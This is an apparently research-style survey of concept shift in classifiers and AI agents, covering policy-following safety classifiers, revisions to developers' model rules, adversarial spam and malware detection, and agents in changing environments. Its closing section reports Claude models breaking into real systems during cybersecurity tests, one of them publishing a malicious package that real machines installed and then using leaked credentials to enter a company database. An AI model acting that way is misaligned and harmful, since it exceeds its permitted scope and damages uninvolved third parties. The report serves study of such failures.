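SingGuard was right 74 percent of the time overall, compared with 65 percent for the general model. The whole improvement came from content that the supplied rules prohibit. SingGuard's accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower when the rules reversed the usual verdict, whether the new verdict was safe or unsafe. The general model's accuracy was 21 points lower when the new verdict was safe and 14 points lower when it was unsafe. SingGuard therefore enforces new rules more often, but the usual verdict seems to influence it at least as much as it influences the general model. Some of these differences might have another cause, since the four groups contain different examples.

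### One image under two policies

A benchmark that tests each example under several policies doesn't need to compare different examples. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,000 test cases built from 265 images. Each image appears under seven or eight policies on average, and almost every image is acceptable under some and prohibited under others. For example, a policy for medical education might allow a photograph containing nudity that a policy for a family service would block.

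To label the cases, Song and colleagues had three AI models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. They took the majority answer for each fact, then used code to apply the policies to those facts. Two labels for the same image can therefore differ only because the policies differ.

The main measure is a paired score. Each pair consists of two cases with the same image and the same kind of risk but opposite correct verdicts, and the model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. A model that always gives an image the same verdict scores zero, however well it recognises dangerous content. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

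| Model | F1 score | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a safety classifier | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner has a slightly higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 but almost never gets both verdicts in a pair right. An ordinary test would therefore not show the difference that matters most after a policy revision. People who labelled the cases without seeing the answers were right 88 to 90 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get both verdicts right in about 79 percent of pairs, so 100 percent is not a realistic target.

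PolicyShiftGuard owes part of its result to training on matched pairs. Each pair shows the model one image with a policy that blocks it and another that permits it. Let s⁺ be the model's score for "block" under the first policy and s⁻ its score for "block" under the second. The training objective includes the penalty

max(0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻))

where m is the gap that the researchers want between the two scores. A model that ignores the policy has equal scores and pays the full penalty m. The penalty disappears once the gap reaches m.

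Before this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version had a paired score of 83.1 on kinds of policy it had trained on and 57.5 on new ones. Afterwards, it scored 73.8 and 70.4. For deployment under changing rules, the gain on new policies probably outweighs the loss on familiar ones. But the 3-billion-parameter version went from 76.2 to 79.0 on familiar policies and from 52.2 to 50.5 on new ones, so the method does not reliably improve performance on new policies. The penalty clearly matters, since training the larger model on the same pairs without it reduced the F1 score from 76.9 to 59.2.

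Song and colleagues also made PolicyShiftGuard's training data with the same pipeline as the test, which gave it practice that the commercial models lacked. And the commercial models are no longer the newest. GPT-5.4 appeared in ChatGPT in March 2026, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date GPT-5.6 Sol to July. Newer models may well do better, especially if they reason before answering. Written reasoning raised the paired score of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.6 to 29.8, but it also increased the time per decision from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds.

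### When developers revise the rules for their own assistants

General-purpose assistants also follow written rules. OpenAI published the first version of its rules, the Model Spec, in 2024 and has revised it several times since. The release notes list changes that altered the correct response to some requests:

- On 12 September 2025, OpenAI placed its most basic rules, now called "root" rules, above system messages, which are instructions that apply to a whole conversation. The two had previously had equal authority. If a system message conflicts with a root rule, the assistant should now follow the rule, whereas the old ranking did not settle the matter.
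- In the same update, OpenAI changed the recommended style of refusal to "safe completion", which is meant to be more helpful and more open about safety limits. A bare refusal that was once good enough may now count as a poor answer.
- On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The assistant should refuse to take part in violent immersive role-play with them. If a 15-year-old asks to act out a bloody battle, the correct response is now to decline, even where the general rules would have allowed the scene.

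The notes summarise these changes without showing the old and new wording side by side, and they describe some updates as clarifications. Even a clarification can cause concept shift. Suppose an ambiguous rule leads half the labelers to accept an answer and half to reject it. If new wording leads all of them to reject it, the probability that "reject" is the correct label rises from 50 to 100 percent.

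Some revisions reflect changes in what models can do, not changes in values. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rules once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations, because earlier models needed to. Newer models learn to do this in training. In August 2026 OpenAI removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", which probably included this advice. A correct answer without the work shown may therefore have broken the guidance in one version and been acceptable in the next.

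Editing the Model Spec does not immediately change a deployed assistant, because OpenAI trains much of the behaviour into the model. OpenAI says that it usually writes the rules for zero to three months ahead and that training may lag behind them. During that time, the model's behaviour can differ from the published rules even if the training worked as intended. A classifier that reads its policy at run time can avoid this delay. OpenAI offers developers that option for some of its teen safety rules, which it released as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

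Revisions also complicate comparisons between models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Newer OpenAI models do better, and the company believes that most of the improvement is real, but it acknowledges a small effect from judging older models by more recent policies. For example, a model released in 2024 can lose marks for an answer that followed the rules at the time.

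Anthropic made a larger change on 21 January 2026, when it replaced the constitution it had published for its Claude models in May 2023. One reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), was that Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning based on principles, with a few absolute limits such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. The new document influences behaviour through training, as Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain in *Claude's Constitution*. It is harder to list the answers that such a change reverses, because a principle such as care for the user's well-being leaves more to the judgement of the person labelling a request than a rule against a certain kind of advice does.

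### Preferences and norms that change slowly

Social norms change without an announced date. For a long time, many English teachers and editors marked "Each user should change their password" as an error because "each user" is singular. The Associated Press began to allow this use of "their" in limited cases in 2017, and the American Psychological Association endorsed it in 2019. Other publishers changed their rules earlier or later, so the old and new rules were both in use for years. This is an example of gradual drift. A writing assistant trained on corrections from 2010 would flag sentences that most editors now accept.

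Preference data can become outdated in the same way. Developers often train assistants on comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers. A common model of such choices gives each answer a reward, r, and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training fits the reward model to the choices in the data. Suppose 8,000 comparisons come from a time when 70 percent of people preferred formal answers, and 2,000 come from this year, when only 30 percent do. In the combined data, formal answers win 62 percent of the time. The reward model gives them the higher reward, and the assistant learns a style that most users no longer prefer.

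A developer can give older comparisons less weight. In this example, formal answers lose their advantage once each old comparison counts less than a quarter as much as a new one. But the developer has to know that preferences have changed. If preferences haven't changed, a weight of one quarter makes the 10,000 comparisons only as informative as 6,400 equally weighted ones. Weighting by age also treats all preferences alike, although people's taste in formatting probably changes faster than their wish for accurate answers.

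It is often hard to tell a change in preferences from a fault in a model. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in February it made the model's tone "more measured and grounded". In March it reduced phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. People might have liked these phrases at first and tired of them later, which would be concept shift, or disliked them from the start, in which case only the model needed correcting. To tell which, a developer could ask new raters to judge pairs of answers that earlier raters had judged. But using the assistant may itself have changed the raters' tastes, a problem discussed in a later section.

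In 2024, Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym, a research environment for studying how values change over much longer periods. It contains historical texts from nine centuries and 18 language models trained to represent different periods. Its tasks include following values as they change and predicting how they will change next. An AI system trained on eighteenth-century values might have defended slavery, and Qiu and colleagues worry that systems trained on today's values could help preserve today's moral mistakes.

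Historical text is an imperfect record of what people valued. For most of the nine centuries, few people could write, and those who could were richer and more often male than the general population. A model trained on their books represents the opinions of that group. Historical text also doesn't contain the moral views of the next century.

### Whose norms define the correct response?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write an advertisement for two concert tickets at four times their original price. Whether the assistant should help depends on who or what defines the correct response.

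| What defines "correct" | The correct response to the ticket request | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Current social norms | Help if most people find such resale acceptable | A change in public opinion |
| The developer's rules | Help unless the rules prohibit it | A new version of the rules |
| A stable principle, such as avoiding serious harm to others | Help unless the sale would cause such harm | New facts about the effects of resale |

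The correct response to an input can differ between the three standards on the same day, and a low error rate under one is weak evidence of a low error rate under the others. If the developer bans such advertisements while public opinion stays the same, concept shift occurs under the second standard but not under the first.

The case for following current norms is that an assistant serves people who live now, and neither a company nor an earlier generation should decide for them. But people disagree, so someone has to choose whose opinions count. If the correct response follows the majority, a drop in support from 51 to 49 percent reverses it, even though hardly anyone has changed their mind. It also seems wrong to call a response correct merely because it is popular, which is the worry behind ProgressGym. Predicting future norms does not solve this problem, because a society's values can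 get worse. Calling a predicted change progress requires a standard other than the trend itself.

OpenAI defends explicit rules by arguing that intelligence alone does not settle how to balance competing values, and that a model told only to be "helpful and safe" would have to set the limits itself. People can read published rules, object to them and see when they change. Explicit rules are also easier to test, since labelers can check an answer against the written text. These are good reasons to publish the rules, but they do not show that a company should have the final say over their content. OpenAI says it has revised the Model Spec in response to public comments, although its own staff approve the final version.

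When classifiers follow whatever policy they receive, other institutions can write the rules too. Chakrabarti and colleagues hope that small online communities will use CoPE to enforce their own standards. They also recognise the danger, citing Freedom House's finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. If a policy prohibits criticism of the government, CoPE is accurate when it flags that criticism, because its F1 score measures agreement with the policy and not whether the policy is just.

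Under stable principles, the correct responses should need revising less often, and the principles also cover situations that no rule anticipated. But a fixed principle can require different responses at different times. If new research showed that expensive resale kept many fans out of concerts, a principle about harm might require the assistant to stop writing advertisements for resold tickets. For an assistant that receives only the request, that would be concept shift, because the correct response to the same input would have changed.

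Principles are also harder to turn into labels. Two careful people can agree that an assistant should avoid serious harm but disagree about whether high ticket prices count. Moderators agree more often when a rule bans any resale above the original price, but the platform may have to revise such a rule whenever an unforeseen case comes up. A developer who wants a measurable error rate therefore has a reason to prefer detailed rules, even though they tend to need more frequent revision.

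Developers often combine these standards. The Model Spec has rules that nobody can override and defaults that users can change, and Claude's constitution combines broad principles with a few absolute prohibitions. Labels based on the absolute prohibitions are likely to stay valid longest. A request for help with a biological weapon should be refused under many versions of a policy, while the preferred tone of an ordinary answer may change within months.

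## Do adversaries change what an input means, or only which inputs arrive?

Platforms announce their policy revisions, but spammers, fraudsters and malware writers try to hide what they change. Sometimes they change only the form of their messages. For example, a spammer might rewrite an advertisement for fake medicine so that a filter no longer recognises it. The input is new, but it still means the same thing, so the correct response is still to block it and all the old labels are still right.

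An old input can also take on a new meaning. Suppose some drug dealers agree that "Is the blue bicycle still for sale?" means a buyer wants drugs. People who want a bicycle still send the same sentence, so the correct response now depends on who sent it.

In a third case, something people trust becomes dangerous while its name stays the same. Programmers download much of their JavaScript code from npm, a public registry of software packages. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) reports that a malicious version of the package jscrambler appeared there on 11 July 2026. Installing it alone ran a hidden program that stole passwords and other credentials. For a programmer who needed the package, the correct answer to "Should I install the latest jscrambler?" changed from yes to no. Anyone who labelled that question between the release and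 the discovery would probably have recorded the wrong answer.

Adding the version number to the question removes the concept shift. Version 8.14.0 was malicious from the start, so the correct answer to "Should I install jscrambler 8.14.0?" has always been no. But records of earlier versions contain no examples of 8.14.0, so the overlap condition fails, as it did for calendar dates.

More information about a package does not always settle whether to trust it. Some npm packages come with provenance, a signed record of where and how they were built. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance. A coding assistant that trusted every package with valid provenance would have been wrong about all ten. The correct answer can also change for many packages at once. Underhill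 (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, reports that credential-stealing malware spread across hundreds of packages after attackers compromised one GitHub account.

### When the same words come from different people

Suppose 990 ordinary users and 10 malicious ones send the bicycle question each month, so 1 percent of the users sending it are malicious. If 200 more malicious users start sending it, that share rises to 210 out of 1,200, or 17.5 percent.

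Whether this changes the correct action depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing a malicious message is ten times as bad as blocking an ordinary one, the platform should block a message when the chance of malice exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. It should have allowed the bicycle question before and should block it now, even though doing so blocks 990 ordinary users.

The rise to 17.5 percent could be label shift or concept shift. Suppose the platform used to carry 99,000 ordinary messages and 1,000 malicious ones a month, with one message per sender. The number of malicious senders might grow while their habits stay the same, or existing malicious senders might switch to the bicycle question.

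| | Before | More malicious senders, same habits | Same number of senders, new habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages | 1,000 | 21,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious messages that use the phrase | 10 | 210 | 210 |
| Share of malicious messages that use the phrase | 1% | 1% | 21% |
| Share of the phrase's uses that are malicious | 1% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Share of all other messages that are malicious | 1% | 17.5% | 0.8% |

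Label shift occurs if malicious senders become more numerous but write as before. The odds of malice rise by a factor of 21 for every wording, and the platform can estimate the increase without new labels. If 200 existing malicious senders switch to the phrase, that changes P(X|Y) but not the class frequencies. This is concept shift because the phrase becomes more suspicious and other messages become slightly less so.

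A label-shift correction would go wrong after such a switch, as it did when the platform narrowed its definition of harm. If a filter misses malicious messages that now use the phrase, the correction underestimates the number of malicious messages.

Knowing each sender's intent would restore the fixed-conditional premise, just as knowing the departure time did for the taxi question. But while an employee who wants a refund will willingly say when the taxi left, a drug dealer has good reason to hide the purpose of a message. The platform could use clues such as account age, but malicious senders can often change those.

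### Classification as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, model this contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains from correct verdicts, loses from mistakes and may have to pay for information about each item. The adversary gains when a malicious item passes as innocent but pays for every change it makes to the item. The game has three steps:

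1. The classifier learns from data that nobody has tampered with.
2. The adversary examines the classifier and disguises malicious items that it would catch, provided that the cheapest successful disguise costs less than the adversary would gain.
3. The classifier works out how the adversary would behave and adjusts its verdicts.

The drawbacks of altering an input limit how far an adversary will go. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it stops selling the product.

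In this model the adversary cannot alter innocent items or the proportion of malicious ones. It changes only P(X|malicious). If A(x) is the item that the adversary sends in place of x, then

P_new(x′ | malicious) = Σ P_old(x | malicious), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The label-shift premise therefore fails whenever the adversary disguises anything. The disguised input x′ changes meaning only if innocent people also send it. In that case, each disguised item makes x′ more likely to be malicious, as with the bicycle question. Otherwise, x′ is a new malicious input, and no existing input changes meaning. A disguise is more likely to cause concept shift the more closely it imitates ordinary messages.

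The inputs that the adversary abandons also change in meaning. Once spammers disguise their emails, an email that looks like old-fashioned spam is more likely to be legitimate than it used to be.

Dalvi and colleagues tested their approach on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer altered the spam, losing 1 unit for each change and gaining 20 for each message delivered, the same filter missed all 481. A filter that anticipated the changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two.

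The recovery depends on the generous assumptions that the filter had the spammer's costs and gains, and that the spammer did not expect the filter to adjust for the disguise. When both sides kept adapting, one version of the game never stabilized. Words that spammers added to look innocent became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and the words then became signs of innocence again. The filter and the spammer caused this recurring drift by reacting to each other.

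### Why a deployed rule invites its own failure

Spammers have no reason to disguise a message until a filter is in use. They then gain most by changing the features that the filter relies on. Dalvi and colleagues note that ordinary methods for concept drift allow for data that changes over time, but not in response to the classifier.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a similar game in which the people being judged need not be malicious. In its example, pupils from homes with many books tend to do better at school. If a school admits pupils based on the number of books in their homes, parents can buy books that nobody will read.

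The model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant may then change an input x to another input y at a cost of c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so changing the input is worthwhile only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury succeeds if its verdict on the changed input is the correct verdict for the original one. In this model, buying books may get a child admitted without making the child a better pupil.

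Suppose that pupils from homes with at least 100 books deserve a place, and that each extra book costs 0.04 on the same scale.

| Published requirement | Families that buy books to qualify | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 books | Those with 51 to 99 | The school admits all of their children by mistake |
| 149 books | Those with 100 to 148 | The school admits exactly the right pupils |

If the requirement is 149 books, a family with 100 can qualify by spending 1.96, but a family with 99 would have to spend 2, which is not worthwhile. The verdicts are then correct, although many deserving families have to buy books they do not want. Choosing a rule from records made before the announcement would have led to the wrong one, because on those records a requirement of 100 makes no mistakes, while a requirement of 149 rejects every deserving pupil with fewer than 149 books.

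The meaning of a book count also changes. Under the 100-book rule, a household with exactly 100 books might have had only 51 a month earlier, so the same count now predicts less success at school. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses this game as a form of performative prediction, in which a system's predictions change the data it receives.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for learning nearly optimal rules when costs have a simple form, as they do for books. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule well is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always do it unless P = NP.

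Hardt and colleagues warn that a rule kept secret as a defence can leak, and that outsiders can often infer it from decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines what happens when people must estimate an unknown rule from examples. Another defence is to rely on features that are expensive to fake. In an experiment with spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues assumed that spammers lose money if they remove the link they want to spread. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when there was little gaming and their model of the costs was inaccurate.

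### How quickly detectors decay

Malware detectors can score well in tests that ignore when each app appeared, then fail soon afterwards. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) examined 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malware. When they mixed the years at random across the training and test sets, two well-known detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on later ones, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Random mixing had let the detectors train on malware families that did not yet exist in 2014.

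Two more recent studies cover a longer period, from 2013 to 2025 but without 2015. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected just over a million Android apps. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used 858,859 apps and combined information about their code, structure and behaviour. The table shows results for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees.

| Measure | Close to the training period | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
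|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score in *LAMDA*, trained on 2013–14 | 97.5% | 59.5% | 47.2% |
| Malware missed in *LAMDA* | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| Harmless apps flagged in *LAMDA* | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| F1 score in *McNdroid*, trained on 2013 | 92.6% | 39.7% | 47.9% |

The share of malware that detectors miss is the best guide here, because F1 also depends on how common malware is in the test set. That proportion varies greatly in *LAMDA*, which has 41,648 malware samples from 2022 but only 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025. Decay is also uneven, since detectors did better on apps from 2019 to 2022 than on those from 2018.

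Malware writers cause only some of this change. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more than malware, probably because Android and its programming tools had changed. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps behave more consistently, since the detectors rarely flagged them by mistake. But harmless apps can change a great deal without being flagged, as long as they don't start to resemble old malware.

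Kamol and colleagues describe the change in features as covariate shift. They measured it by comparing feature distributions, which shows that P(X) changed but cannot show that P(Y|X) stayed the same.

Even the label of an unchanged file can change. Both studies use VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and count an app as malware if at least four programs flag it. When Haque and colleagues compared old and newer results, they found that 1,108 of 21,359 malware samples from 2017 (5.2 percent) now counted as harmless. The figure was 3.2 percent for 2018 and below 1 percent for every other year. Only the evidence about the files had changed, as it did for the Jacobian conjecture.

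Retraining improves detectors, but the improvement doesn't last long. *DRIFT* (2026) studies detectors of internet addresses that malware generates automatically. Detectors trained on 2023 data started with fairly low error rates but got much worse within one or two years. In *McNdroid*, a method that obtained labels for 400 new apps every month and retrained on them reached an F1 score of 70.5 percent on apps from 2018 to 2025, while LightGBM without updates scored 35.7 percent. Both used only features of the code and its declared permissions.

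Email filters may decay less. The classifier in *AURA* (2026) had an F1 score of 98.6 percent on familiar data and 94.4 to 95.0 percent on two collections with phishing and spam from 2015 to 2025. But the harmless emails in both collections came from Enron, which collapsed in 2001, so a classifier could do well partly by telling old emails from new ones. Pendlebury and colleagues warn against this mismatch of dates because it can make a detector look better than it is.

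Fraud detectors can also get worse without any detectable concept shift. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes one that did so although the researchers found no significant change in P(Y|X). Its performance fell most sharply when fraud became much rarer. This is evidence that a changing mix of inputs can considerably degrade a detector by itself, although P(Y|X) may have changed without the researchers detecting it. The error rate can't show whether P(Y|X) changed. *Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026), which concerns phishing, notes that error can rise, fall or stay the same when P(X) and P(Y|X) both change.

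*FraudFox* (2026) describes a fraud detection system, already used in online retail, that adapts to more than one kind of change. It gradually discounts old evidence as fraudsters change tactics, and it can adjust when the business changes its rules, for example by deciding to investigate fewer transactions next month.

### Are attacks on language models only unfamiliar inputs?

One could object that most attacks on language models do not cause concept shift. The correct response to a request for help with a biological weapon is a refusal, whatever the request's wording or language. If an attacker disguises the request and the model answers it, the model has failed to recognise the request in an unfamiliar form. On this view, such attacks are covariate shift without overlap, because P(Y|X) is fixed and the calibration data do not contain the new wording.

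This is right for requests that are harmful whoever makes them, which may well make up most attacks. The malware and fraud studies cannot show what proportion of attacks on language models are of this kind. Malware detectors judge programs, and many programs are harmful whatever the person installing them intends.

The objection is weaker when the right response depends on who is asking. Bank employees and fraudsters might both ask an assistant to write a polite email requesting that customers confirm their details. If more of these requests start coming from fraudsters, the same words are more likely to be used for a crime. An assistant that sees only the words then has the same problem as the platform with the bicycle question. The objection also fails for coding agents that decide whether to install a package by name, because a package can become malicious while its name stays the same.

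A system may be unable to distinguish a new input from an old one. The detectors in *LAMDA* reduce each app to 4,561 yes/no features, so a new malicious app can have exactly the same features as an old harmless one. The detector then receives the same input as before, but the correct answer is different. A safety filter that works from a short numerical summary of a request may miss distinctions that a language model can make from the full text.

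The statistical guarantee for covariate shift does not hold when a disguise produces unfamiliar inputs, because such inputs violate the overlap condition. The repair is still simpler than for concept shift, because the developer can keep the old labels and add examples of the disguise. A phrase that has become a code, or a package that has become malicious, needs new labels.

Relabeling a sample of old inputs can show which repair the system needs, but only if the labelers have information that the input lacks. A labeler who sees only "Is the blue bicycle still for sale?" will mark it as harmless both before and after drug dealers start using it as code.

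## What happens when an agent's actions change the world it is judged in?

An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks such as sending payments or editing files, and its actions can change the correct response to an instruction within minutes. Suppose a company tells an agent to "pay the March invoice" for £400. At first, the correct response is to send £400. Once the agent has sent the money, the correct response to the same words is to send nothing and report that the invoice is paid. Similarly, an agent that receives "Delete the oldest backup" twice because of a network fault should delete only one file.

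### When the agent can see the state

Sequential decision theory describes each situation by its state, which includes everything that matters for choosing the next action, such as whether an invoice has been paid. If the state is part of the input, the correct action for each input stays the same. The agent should always pay an unpaid invoice and report a paid one. Its actions change only how often it meets each state, so they cause covariate shift, not concept shift.

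Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, study this kind of shift in systems that learn to copy an expert. A good driver rarely leaves the road, so records of good driving contain few examples of how to get back onto it. A system that learns from these records may drift onto the verge and then have nothing to copy. If it errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps:

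1. At each of the T steps, it has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake.
2. That mistake can take it into states the expert never visited, where it may be wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T.
3. Multiplying T chances of ε by up to T mistakes gives T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 steps, we would expect 0.1 mistakes if errors did not affect later steps, but the bound allows 10. Error rates measured on the expert's records can therefore be far too low, and weighting cannot correct them where the agent reaches states unlike any in the records.

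Their remedy, called DAgger, is to let the system act, record the states it reaches, ask the expert for the right action in each, and retrain on the old and new examples together. The old examples stay useful because the expert would still do the same thing in the same state. DAgger did better than earlier approaches at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

This reply is correct when the agent's input contains the current state, but real agents often have to infer the state from an unclear message or from something they read several minutes earlier.

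### An unclear reply after a payment

Suppose the agent sends the £400 and the bank's system replies that the status of the payment is unknown. The agent should send the payment again if it failed but not if it went through, and the reply is the same in both cases.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, tested 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download) in this situation. Twelve of their tasks required the agent to change something, for example by making a booking. The first attempt returned an ambiguous status, and the researchers ran each task once where that attempt had made the change and once where it had not.

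| Situation | Tasks completed, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 70 (39%) |
| Ambiguous reply, the change took effect | 67 (37%) |
| Ambiguous reply, the change did not take effect | 14 (8%) |

An agent that always assumed success would produce this pattern. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the relevant state nor successfully retried. Stronger models may check more often, since three of the 15 models tested could not complete any of the benchmark's 24 tasks even under ordinary conditions.

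The unclear reply can also undergo concept shift. If 90 percent of such replies follow successful payments, an agent that sees only the reply will usually be right not to pay again. If the bank then changes its software so that most of them follow failed payments, the agent should usually try again. An agent that checks the account first does not need to know about the change. Engineers can also make the hidden state irrelevant by giving each payment a unique reference and programming the bank's system to ignore duplicates, so that it is always safe to retry.

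### Information that expires during a task

An agent may have seen the correct state and still act on it too late. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built tasks in which a value changes after the agent has read it. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment, and the location of the session changes before it confirms. In another, it approves an insurance payment according to the rule

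approved amount = min(claim − deductible, current limit)

For a claim of £900 with a deductible of £100, the correct amount is £800 if the limit is £1,000. If the limit drops to £600 while the agent is filling in the form, the correct amount becomes £600.

The agents could return to the original page at any time. The researchers varied what appeared on the screen just before the final step.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the source | Current value |
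|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 rechecked the insurance limit without prompting but almost never did so for the clinic. The wording may explain this, because only the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval. The clinic result is the strongest evidence that showing the new value helps more than a reminder to look it up. However, the samples are small, and the improvement for Sonnet 5 is no longer statistically significant after correcting for all the tests in the paper.

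After an agent reads a new value, the old one stays in its context, the running record of what it has read and done. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) presents a 40-task benchmark for this problem. The agent reads altered evidence, and the files then return to their original form while the altered text stays in its context.

Rereading everything before every action would be slow and expensive for an agent. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark whose environments change between tasks without notice. The agent has enough resources to verify its work and correct what has changed, but not to rediscover everything, so it has to judge which of its old observations are likely to be out of date.

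### Benchmarks that change while the agent works

Even information an agent has just checked can become outdated while the agent decides what to do. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service, and the clock keeps running while the model thinks. Messages arrive and appointments change whether or not the agent acts. In one task, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and must update the calendar if she suggests another time. In another, it asks colleagues who should order a taxi and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

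The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios in seven categories. The table shows the share of scenarios that models completed in three of the categories, and the average over all seven.

| Model | Execution (long series of actions) | Adaptability (responding to changes) | Time (meeting deadlines) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 18.2% |
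| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% | 38.1% | 8.1% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 25.8% |

GPT-5 did best overall when it reasoned at length, but in that setting it failed every task with a deadline. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was generating text, its score on those tasks rose from 0 to 34.4 percent. The model could often find the right action, but it took so long that the action was no longer right when it acted.

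These models date from 2025. GPT-5 also ranks first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, but the latest entry there is from September 2025, so it doesn't include newer models. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on four of the categories, including adaptability but not time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.2 percent, the lowest of three frontier models. That score is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 42.1 percent, because *OmnilingualGAIA2* counted a scenario as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, and it ran the agents on different software.

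*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that change itself causes failures. Each of its 227 tasks contains an event that ruins the obvious plan, such as a rise in the price of the cheapest flight just before the agent books it. All four models that were tested on the tasks both with and without these events did better without them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the full benchmark, 35.4 percent, but Anthropic has since replaced it with stronger models. A common error was repeating the original action after it had stopped working.

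Training can reduce such errors. Hui and colleagues edited records of agents' work to remove blind retries and add checks of the current state. Training on these records, followed by practice on similar tasks, raised the score of a small, 4-billion-parameter model from 10.6 to 27.2 percent.

### Claude on the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

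This looks like a case of hidden context. Breaking into a machine is correct in an exercise but wrong on the real internet, and the prompt did not reveal that the models could reach real machines. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. The later assessment revised this view because the models had seen much evidence that the systems were real.

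In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, because, according to a document in the exercise, the target would install a package of that name. When it encountered PyPI's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but at the next step it concluded that the internet was probably simulated after all. It eventually published the package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

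Anthropic later showed the outputs of the model's tools, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly described only about 1 percent as real. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model did not address it in 27 percent of cases. But in the other 72 percent, it described the outputs as part of the simulation.

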